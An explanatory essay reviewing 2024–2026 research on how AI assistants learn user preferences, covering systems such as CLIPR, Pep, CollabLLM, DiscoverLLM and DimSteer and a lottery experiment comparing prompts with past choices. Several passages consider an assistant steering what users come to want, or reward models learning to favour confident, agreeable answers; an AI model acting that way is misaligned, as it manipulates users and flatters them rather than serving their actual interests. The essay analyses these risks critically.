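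A language model can learn to do some of this work by itself. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small model to imitate a Bayesian questioner, including its running estimates of a simulated user's taste in films. After ten pairwise questions, the untrained model recommended a film that was on average halfway down the user's ranking of the unseen films. The trained model's pick was 10 percent of the way down, and the Bayesian questioner's was 7 percent. But the skill did not carry over to a type of task missing from the training, so a developer would still need a working Bayesian questioner for each new type of task.

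### Interests outside the list

OPEN can only learn about the ten topics that GPT-4 names at the start. If a reader cares most about the history of her own town and GPT-4 didn't list it, no comparison will include it. Her answers will still reduce uncertainty about the ten listed topics, so the estimates of her preferences can become quite certain while leaving out what she cares about most. Expected information gain doesn't reveal this gap, because it measures uncertainty only about the features in the model.

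The invented examples can make this problem worse. GPT-4 might illustrate "arts and travel" with an article about an old theatre in a town like hers. If she picks it for the local history, OPEN still raises her weights for arts and travel. Handa and colleagues acknowledge the fixed list as a limitation and suggest that a later version could add features during the conversation.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe CLIPR (Conversational Learning for Inferring Preferences and Reasoning), a system that looks for preferences the conversation has not yet covered. It starts with a small set of example requests, each with several acceptable responses and no indication of which one the user would like. For "get me something to drink with my sandwich", the options might be iced tea, water and hot coffee. Before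 each question, a language model compares these examples with the conversation so far and looks for any dimension on which the options differ and the user has not yet said what she wants. If she has already asked for cold drinks, the system does not need to ask about temperature but could still ask about sweetness.

When the language model determines that it has enough information, it writes the user's preferences as a numbered list of rules. If its decisions later become unexpectedly poor, it asks the user more questions. It accepts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged.

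CLIPR's rules are readable, which makes mistakes easier to catch. In an excerpt from the user study, a participant says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR's rule is to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. For someone who finishes lunch at 1 pm, that rules out coffee an hour too early. The user can see the mistake in the list of rules and correct it, whereas in OPEN she would have to find it in a set of weights.

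On three benchmarks with simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action more often than GATE did, for example 83.3 percent of the time against 64.0 in a kitchen task. Some of this lead may come from CLIPR also learning which of its decisions were wrong, rather than from better questions. In the study with 30 people, CLIPR scored 84.0 percent on scenarios similar to the examples, and GATE scored 69.5. On less familiar scenarios, CLIPR scored 87.3 and GATE 85.3, too small a difference to show which was better. Hyk and Saisubramanian held the preference profile fixed across methods and attribute the differences to how each method represents preferences, so the study supports written rules more than the search for open dimensions. When they ran the same scenarios with simulated users and let GATE ask 15 questions, GATE got all of the familiar ones right and CLIPR got 94.6 percent.

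CLIPR only partly answers the objection to a fixed list. Its dimensions come from the examples, which Hyk and Saisubramanian assume cover what matters to the user. If every drink in the examples is cold, comparing them will never identify temperature as a dimension. Users answer in their own words, so they can mention something that no example covers, but they have to think of it themselves. Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume that preferences stay the same. If a user changes her mind, a rule that fits her new preference may fail the check against her old decisions.

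### Preferences inferred from other people

In OPEN, the ten weights start out independent, so a question about science and sport reveals little about cooking. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps using the preferences of earlier users. Its system, Pep (Preference Elicitation with Priors), learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions about how she would like an answer written and predicts the rest of her profile. A task has 20 to 30 possible criteria, such as formality or level of detail, and a typical user cares about only two to four of them.

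Suppose that 50 of 100 earlier users want a formal tone, and 40 of those also want exact definitions. The other 50 want a casual tone, and 10 of them want definitions. Before the system asks a new user anything, the probability that she wants definitions is 0.5. Once she asks for a formal tone, it rises to 0.8, even though the system hasn't asked her about definitions. Pep makes such predictions for all the criteria at once, using simple regressions with about 10,000 parameters in total.

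Bose and colleagues tested Pep with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. On their scale, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with the user's full profile scores 100. Pep averaged 80.8, and a language model trained by trial and error to ask good questions averaged 68.5. But assuming that every user had average preferences, without asking any questions, scored 75.5. Pep's five questions added only about five points to that, so most of its score came from the preferences of people in general.

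Choosing the questions carefully made little difference here. After five questions, adaptive selection closed 24 percent of the gap between the no-questions baseline and a perfect score, and random selection closed 21 percent, so adaptive selection saved about one question per user. Random selection probably did nearly as well because almost any answer helps predict a user's other preferences when preferences are strongly correlated. When the researchers removed the correlations, asking more questions barely helped.

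When a system infers preferences in this way, it attributes to the user a preference she may never have examined. Bose and colleagues observe that people who worry about the safety of a medicine often want reassurance rather than clinical detail. Suppose a pregnant woman with a headache tells Pep that safety matters most to her. Pep may then leave out the clinical detail, and she may never find out that she had a choice. The inference is wrong if she would have wanted the detail, and if she has no view yet, Pep has decided for her before she could form one.

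The benchmark cannot detect this second problem. Each simulated user has a fixed profile that lists which criteria matter to her and what she wants on each, so all her preferences already exist and a prediction is either right or wrong. Bose and colleagues say their work does not address how to help people form preferences they have not considered, and they warn against relying too much on inferred preferences.

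Still, an assistant cannot ask 30 questions before answering a question about a headache, and a generic answer also assumes something about what she wants. A guess based on her answers will usually serve her better than one that ignores them. The objection is stronger when the system stores the guess as her preference without telling her. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when a response relies on inference and let users correct it. Here, the assistant could add one line saying that it has kept the answer brief and reassuring, and offering the clinical detail if she would like it.

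## Saying or choosing: which tells an AI more about a person

GATE relies mostly on what people say about themselves, and OPEN on what they choose. Those studies make it hard to tell which is more informative, because each person used only one method. Early in 2026, researchers collected both kinds of evidence from the same 267 American adults, in an experiment with small gambles for real money.

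### The lottery experiment

The participants, recruited through Prolific, first made 13 choices between two lotteries, for example between $3 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4. They also wrote a prompt telling an AI how to make such choices for them. In a second round, they chose between another 13 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predicted the second-round choices twice, once from the prompt alone and once from the first 13 choices alone. The score is the share of these predictions that were correct, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

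Participants had a good reason to write a useful prompt, because the researchers paid out the prize from one lottery picked at random, which could be one that Claude had chosen for them. The researchers left out six people whose prompts contained no useful information (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text, because an AI might have written it.

Claude correctly predicted 74 percent of the second-round choices from earlier choices and 71 percent from prompts. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. As few as two earlier choices were as useful for prediction as a prompt. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to all 13 choices, predicted 75 percent correctly, so Claude was probably using most of the information in those choices.

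Claude can predict well from two choices here partly because it can assume that people like money and are usually wary of risk, and because nearly everyone picks the same lottery in two of the 13 pairs. Even with no information about a person, it should be right more than 50 percent of the time.

### Why the prompts fell short

The researchers attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty turning their preferences into prompts. To test this, they had Claude use each prompt to predict the choices its writer had made beforehand, and it got only 70 percent right. People do not choose consistently enough for any description to reach 100 percent, so the researchers also had Claude write its own description of each person from the same 13 choices. These descriptions predicted 80 percent of the first-round choices and 73 percent of the second-round ones, about as well as the choices themselves.

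Most of the useful information could therefore be put into words, but the participants had not done so. Effort may explain part of this. Their prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546, and few people would write that much about small gambles in a 27-minute session. But length alone does not make a good description. GPT-5.4 scored 71 percent when it made predictions from its own descriptions, no better than the 72 percent it got from the participants' prompts. It scored 74 percent with Claude's descriptions.

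The wording of the prompts suggests what went wrong. Participants more often used words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude more often used "expected" and "value" (a lottery's expected value is its average payoff). In one second-round pair, the first lottery offered equal chances of $15 and $11.50, and the second offered a 25 percent chance of $15.50 and a 75 percent chance of $2.50. An AI told to go for the highest prize would take the second lottery, although hardly anyone would risk so much for an extra 50 cents. The person who wrote that instruction would notice the problem if she saw the pair, but she had to write it before knowing which pairs were coming.

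### People whose choices do not fit a simple rule

The gap was largest for people whose choices followed patterns named after the French economist Maurice Allais. One set of first-round questions illustrates these patterns.

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
| Small risk | $3 for certain | 20% chance of $4, 75% chance of $3, 5% chance of nothing |
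| Long odds | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

According to expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, a person multiplies how good each prize is to her by its probability, adds up the results and takes the lottery with the higher total. Write u(3) and u(4) for how good $3 and $4 are to her, and count winning nothing as zero. If she takes the certain $3 in the sure-thing pair, then

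u(3) > 0.8 × u(4).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3) > 0.2 × u(4),

so she should also take the 25 percent chance of $3 in the long-odds pair. Many people take the 20 percent chance of $4 instead, which economists call the common ratio effect.

The small-risk pair leads to the same inequality. A certain $3 is the same as a 75 percent chance of $3 plus a further 25 percent chance of $3, so both options include a 75 percent chance of $3. Removing that shared chance leaves the long-odds pair. Someone who takes the certain $3 here but chooses the chance of $4 in the long-odds pair shows the common consequence effect.

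Some people switch in the opposite direction, and the researchers also counted these reversals, up to four per person. They estimate that for people with no reversals, Claude predicted 78 percent of choices from past choices and 77 percent from prompts. For people with four reversals, the figures were 67 and 61 percent. The evidence that this gap widens with more reversals was only marginally significant when Claude made the predictions, but much stronger when GPT-5.4 did.

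This fits the researchers' explanation. "Play it safe" is a good description of someone who always takes the safer lottery. A person who wants certainty when she can have it, but the bigger prize when both prizes are unlikely, follows a more complicated rule, perhaps without noticing. Her 13 choices include examples of both preferences. However, people with more reversals were harder to predict from either what they said or what they chose, so some of their choices may have been close to arbitrary.

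### Picking the less accurate method

Participants also decided whether Claude should use their prompt or their past choices on their behalf, and 61 percent picked their past choices. About 36 percent of all participants picked the method that was less accurate for them. Among those who picked the prompt, nearly half did.

Some of them were unlucky, because with an average gap of less than half a choice, chance partly determines which method does better for a particular person over 13 choices. The participants also guessed, with money at stake, how many choices each method would predict, and the researchers found that participants misjudged how the two compared. A developer who lets users either describe themselves or share their history therefore cannot assume that they will pick whichever predicts them better. Users may also like prompts for other reasons, such as being able to read and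 change them.

Claude scored 72 percent when given both the prompt and the choices, less than with the choices alone. The two sources led to different predictions about a quarter of the time, and Claude followed the prompt in 66 percent of those conflicts. The overall scores imply that the choices led to the right prediction in about 56 percent of the conflicts and the prompt in the other 44 percent, so the prompts still contained useful information. GPT-5.4 followed the choices in 60 percent of the same conflicts and was right in 59 percent, slightly better than if it had always followed the choices.

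### Stated priorities and actual ratings

People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help with. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important of four factors. But across their 750 choices, urgency had no overall effect, and the effort of writing the email mattered most. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, compared with 58.9 percent for one that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3 percent for one based on their behaviour.

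Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong, because participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18). Participants also wanted help with urgent emails more often when they were routine than when they were unusual. This difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, urgency could matter in particular cases without showing up in the average.

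*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a much larger analysis, found that how well people's words match their behaviour depends on how one measures the qualities they name. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about various qualities in an AI's answers. The analysis covers seven of these: factuality, helpfulness, safety, fluency, creativity, a range of viewpoints, and fit with the person's values. In each conversation, up to four models then answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

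Chen and colleagues first measured the seven qualities from the text alone. For factuality, a program counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety it counted cautionary phrases. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reward these features noticeably more. The researchers then measured the qualities using other participants' opinions of the model that had written each answer. This time, priorities matched ratings. People who cared more about safety, for example, gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found safe. The match disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality.

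This is probably because the text measures did not capture what people perceive. Participants did not find answers with more numbers and names noticeably more factual, but they did find longer answers more factual. A woman who cares about facts may therefore rate long answers higher even if she doesn't want length itself, and the survey had no question about length. Her stated priority can be sincere and still be of little use for predicting which features of a text she will rate highly.

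However, the match with other people's opinions was weak. A priority one standard deviation higher added about 0.9 points for each standard deviation in how strong others found the model, while a one-standard-deviation increase in length added 5.6 points. Averaging many people's opinions also gives a more reliable measure than a word count does, which could explain part of the difference.

People's statements were more informative when they were concrete. Participants could comment on each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The relative importance participants assigned to the seven qualities did not detectably improve on what these requests showed. The program that searched the comments missed about four in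 five such requests, so the comments may well contain more than it found.

But none of this helped much with predicting which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model of average tastes was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding people's stated priorities did not improve it, nor did adding the tastes implied by their ratings in other conversations. Adding their comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of average tastes raised it by 1.11.

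In the lottery experiment, two choices were as informative as a prompt, but here a typical participant's six conversations were too few to estimate her tastes reliably. Choices between lotteries depend largely on how much risk a person will accept, so one choice helps predict the next. AI answers can differ in many more ways, and Chen and colleagues found that how much people care about length, for example, also depends on what they ask about.

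### When choices mislead

Choices may reflect habit, temptation or superficial features of the options. If a man asks a shopping assistant for healthy food but buys crisps every Friday, an assistant that learns from his purchases will correctly predict crisps. That would count as a success on a test with held-out choices, even though he was asking for help to change this habit.

The lottery experiment has the same weakness, because it scores both methods against participants' later choices. Suppose a participant takes the safer lottery out of nervousness but tells Claude to go for the higher average payoff, because she wants it to be bolder than she is. Whenever Claude follows her prompt and takes a risk that she then avoids, that counts as an error. The payment rules also gave her a reason to write such a prompt, since she could win the prizes from Claude's choices whether or not they matched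 her own.

This objection cannot explain the whole gap. On the pairs with an obviously better lottery, Claude was right 99 percent of the time when it worked from participants' choices and 95 percent when it worked from their prompts. Few participants are likely to have wanted an AI to take the worse lottery, so most of the extra errors are probably real failures of the prompts. The objection is stronger outside the experiment. The researchers note that their task leaves out temptation and the wish to look good, and that when these matter, it is unclear which preference is the true one.

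Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with their own views. If a developer trains a reward model on people's ratings of AI answers, the model may learn to score confident, agreeable answers highly. If someone says she wants accurate answers, her statement is better evidence of what she wants than her ratings are, even if her ratings better predict how she will rate the next answer.

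A person's past choices predict what she will do next better than her words do, but her words are often better evidence of what she would like to change. When the two conflict, a system could describe the pattern in her choices and ask about it. For instance, it could tell a user that she tends to rate longer answers higher and ask whether she wants them. If she says she had taken length as a sign of care, the system has good reason to follow her words over her ratings.

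### From lotteries to open-ended requests

The lottery results don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that open-ended questions worked better than having people label articles, which is a simple kind of choice. No AI asked questions in the lottery experiment, so choices were compared only with prompts that people wrote without help, which GATE's questions also outperformed in most settings. Both methods helped by giving people something to respond to, whether a question or a pair of lotteries. Labels may also have done worse because a person's interest in one article does little to predict their interest in another, unless the articles share a subject.

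The lottery task was also unusually well suited to learning from choices. Each pair had only two options and showed every prize and probability. Several second-round pairs were slight variations on first-round ones, so Claude often had the person's answer to nearly the same question. Most requests to an AI assistant lack these features. A woman who wants help with a speech for her sister's wedding, for example, has probably never chosen between wedding speeches, so the assistant has no past choices to learn from.

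The assistant could quickly learn whether she wants jokes by writing two openings and asking which she prefers. But suppose she does not want the speech to mention her sister's first marriage. If a draft mentions it, she will reject the draft, and the assistant will have to guess which sentence was the problem. She could rule the subject out in a few words if she thinks of it before the assistant starts writing.

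## Training a model to help users form intentions: DiscoverLLM

An assistant helping with the wedding speech might ask the woman what tone she wants, but if she has never given a speech, she may have no idea. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a conversation with this problem. A user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets a neutral, formal draft. The user feels that it's wrong but can't say why, and asks for a unique tone. The assistant asks what type of unique tone, and the user doesn't know. The next draft feels too emotional, and a toned-down version feels too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that the essay should reveal something personal but keep the emotion restrained.

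The assistant's question produced no useful answer, but the two failed drafts showed the user which extremes to avoid. Software designers have long followed the principle that recognising something is easier than recalling it, which is why menus list commands that users would otherwise have to remember. She can judge a draft just by reading it and noticing how she reacts, whereas to say what tone she wants, she has to think of the possible tones and find a word for one of them.

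This works for tone because she can judge a tone by reading it. It would not work for the soles of hiking boots, because a first-time buyer has to learn about soles before she can judge them. CoPref addresses that problem.

### Models trained to ask about existing goals

Developers usually train language models to give a single good answer, which gives the models little reason to ask anything first. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, tried to correct this by letting a small model practise its questions on simulated users:

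1. GPT-4 invents a persona, such as June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn. It then writes an ideal answer for June to an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview.
2. The small model, which knows the request but not the persona, holds ten short conversations with another model that plays June.
3. A program keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable, according to the original version of the small model.
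4. The researchers train the small model on the conversations they kept, along with its own answers, and repeat the process.

After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's in 72 percent of comparisons. Better questions explain only part of this. When the original model wrote answers based on the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57 percent of comparisons, and only 50 percent after a third round. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better use of what users said. Andukuri and colleagues tested the model only on simulated users.

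Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a model for how the conversation turns out later. For each response, a program simulates the next few turns, with GPT-4o mini playing the user, and averages this score over the simulated conversations:

score = success at goal g − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and λ sets how heavily length counts. Another language model rates how engaging the conversation was. In the document-writing task, g is an existing article, and success is measured by how closely the final text resembles it. A clarifying question doesn't improve the text immediately, but it can earn a high score if the user's reply leads to a better text two turns later.

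In a study with 201 people, users of CollabLLM reported 17.6 percent higher satisfaction than users of the untrained model and finished 10.4 percent faster. One user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Real users may therefore have formed new preferences while talking to CollabLLM, although Wu and colleagues had trained it on simulated users whose goals were fixed in advance.

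The simulated users in both projects have information to draw on when the model asks a question. June's persona describes her tastes, and the user in the writing task has a summary of the target article. A model trained with these users learns that a sensible question usually gets a useful answer, but it gets no practice with someone who wants "a unique tone" and can't say more.

### A simulated user who cannot answer yet

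Kim and colleagues built a simulated user of this kind. They represent what the user wants as a tree of "intents", which are requirements for the finished work, with broad intents at the top and more specific ones branching off below. In a tree for a poem, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat".

To build the trees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the specific features of an existing story, article or drawing, rewrites them in increasingly general terms and arranges the results hierarchically. For example, a poem about a cat is used to create a simulated user who starts out wanting a poem about an animal. In the tests, each work produced an average of about 27 intents in five or six trees, which covered aspects such as subject, tone and structure.

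An intent can be in one of three states, which determine what the simulated user can say about it:

- **Undiscovered:** the user can say only that something is wrong, for example that the subject doesn't feel right.
- **Emerging:** the user can hint at a direction, such as a smaller, more domestic animal.
- **Discovered:** the user can ask for it directly, for example a cat instead of a dog.

The user can discover an intent only after discovering the broader one above it. The user discovers an intent most quickly through direct engagement, when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows something that satisfies it. For example, a poem about a dog satisfies "includes a pet", so the user immediately discovers that intent. An open question such as "What type of pet?" does not help the user discover "cat".

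Tangential engagement means showing a near miss, something related to the hidden intent that does not match it, such as a dog when the intent is a cat. Each near miss in a response adds 0.25 to a score, and each intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the intent moves up one state and the threshold returns to its starting value. If not, the program subtracts the score from the threshold, so that later near misses are more likely to move the intent up. Kim and colleagues chose this rule because people also learn what they want by seeing what they do not want.

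The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for length:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

The length penalty starts after 250 tokens and grows by 0.001 points per token, up to a maximum of 1. Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 500 tokens for the final stage of training.

### A worked conversation

Suppose the simulated user asks for a poem with an animal in it. The user has discovered "animal" but not "pet" or "cat". The threshold is 0.6 for "pet" and 0.8 for "cat".

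| Turn | Assistant's response | Tokens | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A poem about a wolf | 350 | One near miss lowers the threshold for "pet" to 0.35 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 |
| 2 | Openings about a fox, an owl and a whale | 400 | Three near misses score 0.75, so "pet" is emerging | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 |
| 3 | A poem about a dog | 300 | "Pet" is discovered, and the threshold for "cat" drops to 0.55 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
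| 4 | "What type of pet would you like?" | 10 | None | 0 |
| 5 | Openings about a cat, a rabbit and a parrot | 450 | "Cat" is discovered | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |

The total is 1.50 points. After the wolf, the user can only say that the animal isn't quite right. After the second turn, the user hints at something more domestic, and after the dog, the user says it might be another type of pet. The question in turn 4 gets no useful reply because the user has not yet discovered that they want a cat.

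The formula has some odd consequences. The three openings in turn 2 helped the user, but they scored lower than the useless question in turn 4, because an intent that is only emerging doesn't count towards the reward. A poem about a cat in turn 1 would have scored two points, since a cat is also a pet, so the formula rewards a lucky guess more than patient exploration. The length penalty stops growing once a response reaches 1,250 tokens, so a single discovery makes up for any length. Kim and colleagues intended this, because they wanted discovery to matter more than brevity.

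### Results with simulated users

To produce training data, Kim and colleagues had two larger models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, respond to the simulated user at every turn, and instructed GPT-4.1 to explore. A program kept whichever response earned the higher reward and continued the conversation from there. The researchers then trained versions of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions learned to imitate the higher-reward responses, some to prefer them over the lower-reward ones, and some to do both. One version of Qwen was also trained directly in conversation with the simulated user.

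The discovery score is roughly the share of intents that the user has discovered after five turns. It leaves out intents that every model uncovered or that none did. An intent that is still emerging counts as half.

| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, with a prompt to explore | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
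| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 51.6 |

Training helped most with Qwen's writing. It did not improve Llama's score on technical writing, although the trained version reached the same score with 11 percent fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues think the score did not improve because the technical texts, which were news articles, share conventions that a draft has to get right first, and the trained model varied those conventions too.

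The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because it shows whichever version did best on each task. The version of Qwen that learned both to imitate and to prefer the winning responses scored 44.0 in creative writing but only 42.6 in drawing, lower than Qwen scored there without training. More discovery also did not lead to much better work. In creative writing, Qwen's final text satisfied 30.8 percent of the most specific intents with a prompt and 33.7 percent with the full training.

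Before training, Qwen almost always responded to vague feedback by revising the same draft. In one conversation, the user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the company's CEO, but was unsure about the setting and the technology. Untrained Qwen changed minor details. The trained version offered three distinct directions, which helped the user realize they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. Kim and colleagues found that always offering options was not ideal either. Sometimes a model has to develop one option before the user can discover more specifically what they want from it.

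CollabLLM scored 37.3 in creative writing, slightly below the Llama model it was built on. Kim and colleagues explain that it mostly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated user could not answer. The low score is partly due to the simulation's rules, since a real person can often answer such questions.

They also compared the models on a writing task based on Wu and colleagues' own, in which the simulated user has a complete goal from the start. DiscoverLLM's final texts were again closer to the target, scoring 0.274 on a 0-to-1 measure of textual overlap, compared with 0.214 for CollabLLM. So the training does not seem to make a model worse at helping people who already know what they want.

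The results also held when Kim and colleagues had other language models play the user and when they changed some of the rules. DiscoverLLM led the best alternative by 6 to 9 percent in all four variations. But every variation kept the most important assumption, that the tree exists before the conversation starts.

### The study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people through Prolific to write a story, a poem or a personal essay. They randomly assigned each person to untrained Qwen, Qwen prompted to explore, or the DiscoverLLM version of Qwen that had scored 44.0 in the creative-writing simulation. After at least eight turns, participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

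Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84 percent gave a rating of 8 or higher, compared with 80 percent for untrained Qwen and 72 percent for prompted Qwen. These percentages fit three groups of 25, with 21, 20 and 18 people giving those ratings. If the groups were that size, DiscoverLLM led the untrained model by one person and the prompted model by three, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

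There is somewhat better evidence that DiscoverLLM satisfies people sooner. Participants rated it higher than the other models after three turns, and the others caught up only after more turns. Speed was also the clearest advantage of the GATE interviews over written prompts.

Prompted Qwen ranked above untrained Qwen for creative writing in the simulation, but not among the participants. Some participants complained that the prompted version "wasted time" before it started on the task. The difference amounts to only about two people, so it may mean nothing. But the simulation does not account for impatience, because the simulated user never loses interest and always stays for five turns.

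Participants' comments suggest that their experiences differed. One said that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", which sounds like the model brought out a latent preference. Someone using the prompted version said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", which sounds more like constructing a new preference. Another DiscoverLLM user complained that the model removed an idea when asked to adjust it. Such comments are weak evidence, though, because a person who adopts a suggestion may soon feel that she had wanted it all along, and would then praise the model for knowing her needs.

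### Why the simulation cannot show steering

The simulated user can discover only what is already in the tree. If the tree contains a cat, a poem about a dog may bring the user closer to discovering the cat, but the user will never come to want a dog. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and form their intents entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Their simulation models discovery, so the assistant "can only surface possibilities users are already disposed toward".

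A real woman who asked for a poem with an animal might find the dog charming and stop there, even though she might have been just as happy with the cat if she had seen it first. The assistant's choice of example would then have partly determined what she wanted. The discovery score doesn't measure how often this happens, because it cannot happen to the simulated user.

The same reward could encourage steering if the user's preferences were not fixed. If a simulated user came to want whichever pet appeared first, the assistant would earn one point whether it showed a cat, a dog or a parrot, so it would have no reason to show more than one. The length penalty would also favour showing only one, because three openings usually take more tokens. With a fixed tree, the assistant has to offer several options because it doesn't know which one the user will recognise.

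The simulation assumes that a user never abandons an intent after discovering it. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against real behaviour by having a language model search all 75 conversations from the user study for changes of mind, then reviewing every flagged case by hand. Only 4 conversations (5.3 percent) contained a real reversal, such as a request for free verse followed by a request for rhyme.

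This supports the assumption that people mostly add detail to what they want instead of reversing it, at least in a writing task of about 15 minutes. The count of four is probably a minimum, since nobody reviewed the conversations that the language model did not flag. The researchers also did not count cases where a user tried one of DiscoverLLM's suggested directions and then switched to another, because they saw this as browsing.

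But a model can steer users even if they rarely change their minds. The woman who settles for the dog and likes the finished poem never changes her mind, so her conversation looks the same as if she had wanted a dog from the start. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to randomize which pet people see first and compare what they end up wanting.

Complete drafts may carry more of this risk than rough options. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to move away from a finished-looking AI draft, and they present exploration in small steps partly as a remedy. But offering several options helps only if they differ, and three similar openings would give the woman less choice than she appears to have. The researchers found that their models' suggestions often lacked variety, and one participant called them "a bit standardised".

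### Sliders for unnamed styles

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a writing tool from October 2026, lets people recognise a direction for changing a draft without choosing between complete alternatives. It has a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, respond to the same request 30 times. For each response, it averages the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while writing. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions in which the 30 responses differ most.

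The tool keeps up to three of these directions. Another language model compares responses from the two ends of each direction and gives it a short name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". The writer sees each direction as a slider, with sample text for both ends. Moving a slider changes the model's activations while it writes a new version:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · Σ α_k v_k

Here h is the model's activation at the current position in the text, and ‖h‖ is its length. Each v_k is the direction for one slider, scaled to a length of 1, and α_k is the slider's position, between −1.5 and 1.5. With one slider at 0.5 and the rest at 0, the tool adds a vector half as long as h. The writer can compare the new text with the old and undo the change.

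In the user study, 16 people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. The median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 5 with typed instructions, and the average time per draft was 3.2 minutes compared with 5.7. Participants felt about equally successful with both.

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This is good evidence that showing people options can bring out wishes that a blank text box does not. It is less clear whether the participants had those wishes beforehand. The researchers had told them to rely on the sliders in this part of the study, so they may have come to want the changes partly because the sliders offered them.

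Before they saw the sliders, participants also wrote down what they intended to change, which gives some indication of where their preferences came from. One wanted a workplace message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they had meant. That person already had the preference, and the slider gave them a better word for it. Another was unsure what to ask for and then chose "Vividness" and "Sensory" as things to try, which looks more like a preference that was still forming. A third wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance", an effect they hadn't known how to describe.

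A slider shows both ends of a range and lets the writer choose the direction, so it probably influences the writer less than a single finished draft does. But it still draws attention to some qualities over others. DimSteer bases its sliders on differences among the versions the model writes, so if all 30 versions of a team announcement are cheerful, it may offer no slider for a more sober tone. In an earlier test by the same researchers, eight people made 245 requests for changes in style. The two most prominent directions of variation for each prompt covered, on average, only 43.6 percent of the kinds of change people had asked for.

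How much the analysis of activations contributes is also uncertain. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people DimSteer's slider names alongside names from an ordinary chat model. The participants judged 81 percent of DimSteer's names useful and 84 percent of the chat model's, but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (29 percent against 17 percent). The participants saw only the names, so this comparison does not show which set would have worked better as sliders.

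The 16 writers split evenly on which interface they would prefer for their own work, although 14 found the sliders took less effort. Those who preferred typing liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both methods together. DimSteer already allows this outside the study, and writers can also create a new slider by typing the name of a quality.

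## Teaching users enough to have a preference: the CoShop benchmark

A shopper who doesn't know what a stiff sole does can't say how stiff she wants her hiking boots to be until someone explains it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that AI agents, which search and act on a user's behalf, rarely explain features this way because their developers assume an expert user. Such a user has a preference about every feature and can state it when asked, so the agent only needs to ask enough questions.

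A first-time buyer may not know that boots come in different widths, or that the depth of the lugs (the ridges under the sole) affects which ground she can safely walk on. She cannot answer questions about either, and she may overlook the best pair the agent suggests if its main advantage is its width. Saracay and colleagues therefore built CoPref, a model of how such users form preferences, and CoShop, a shopping benchmark based on it.

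### What a question, an example and an explanation can do

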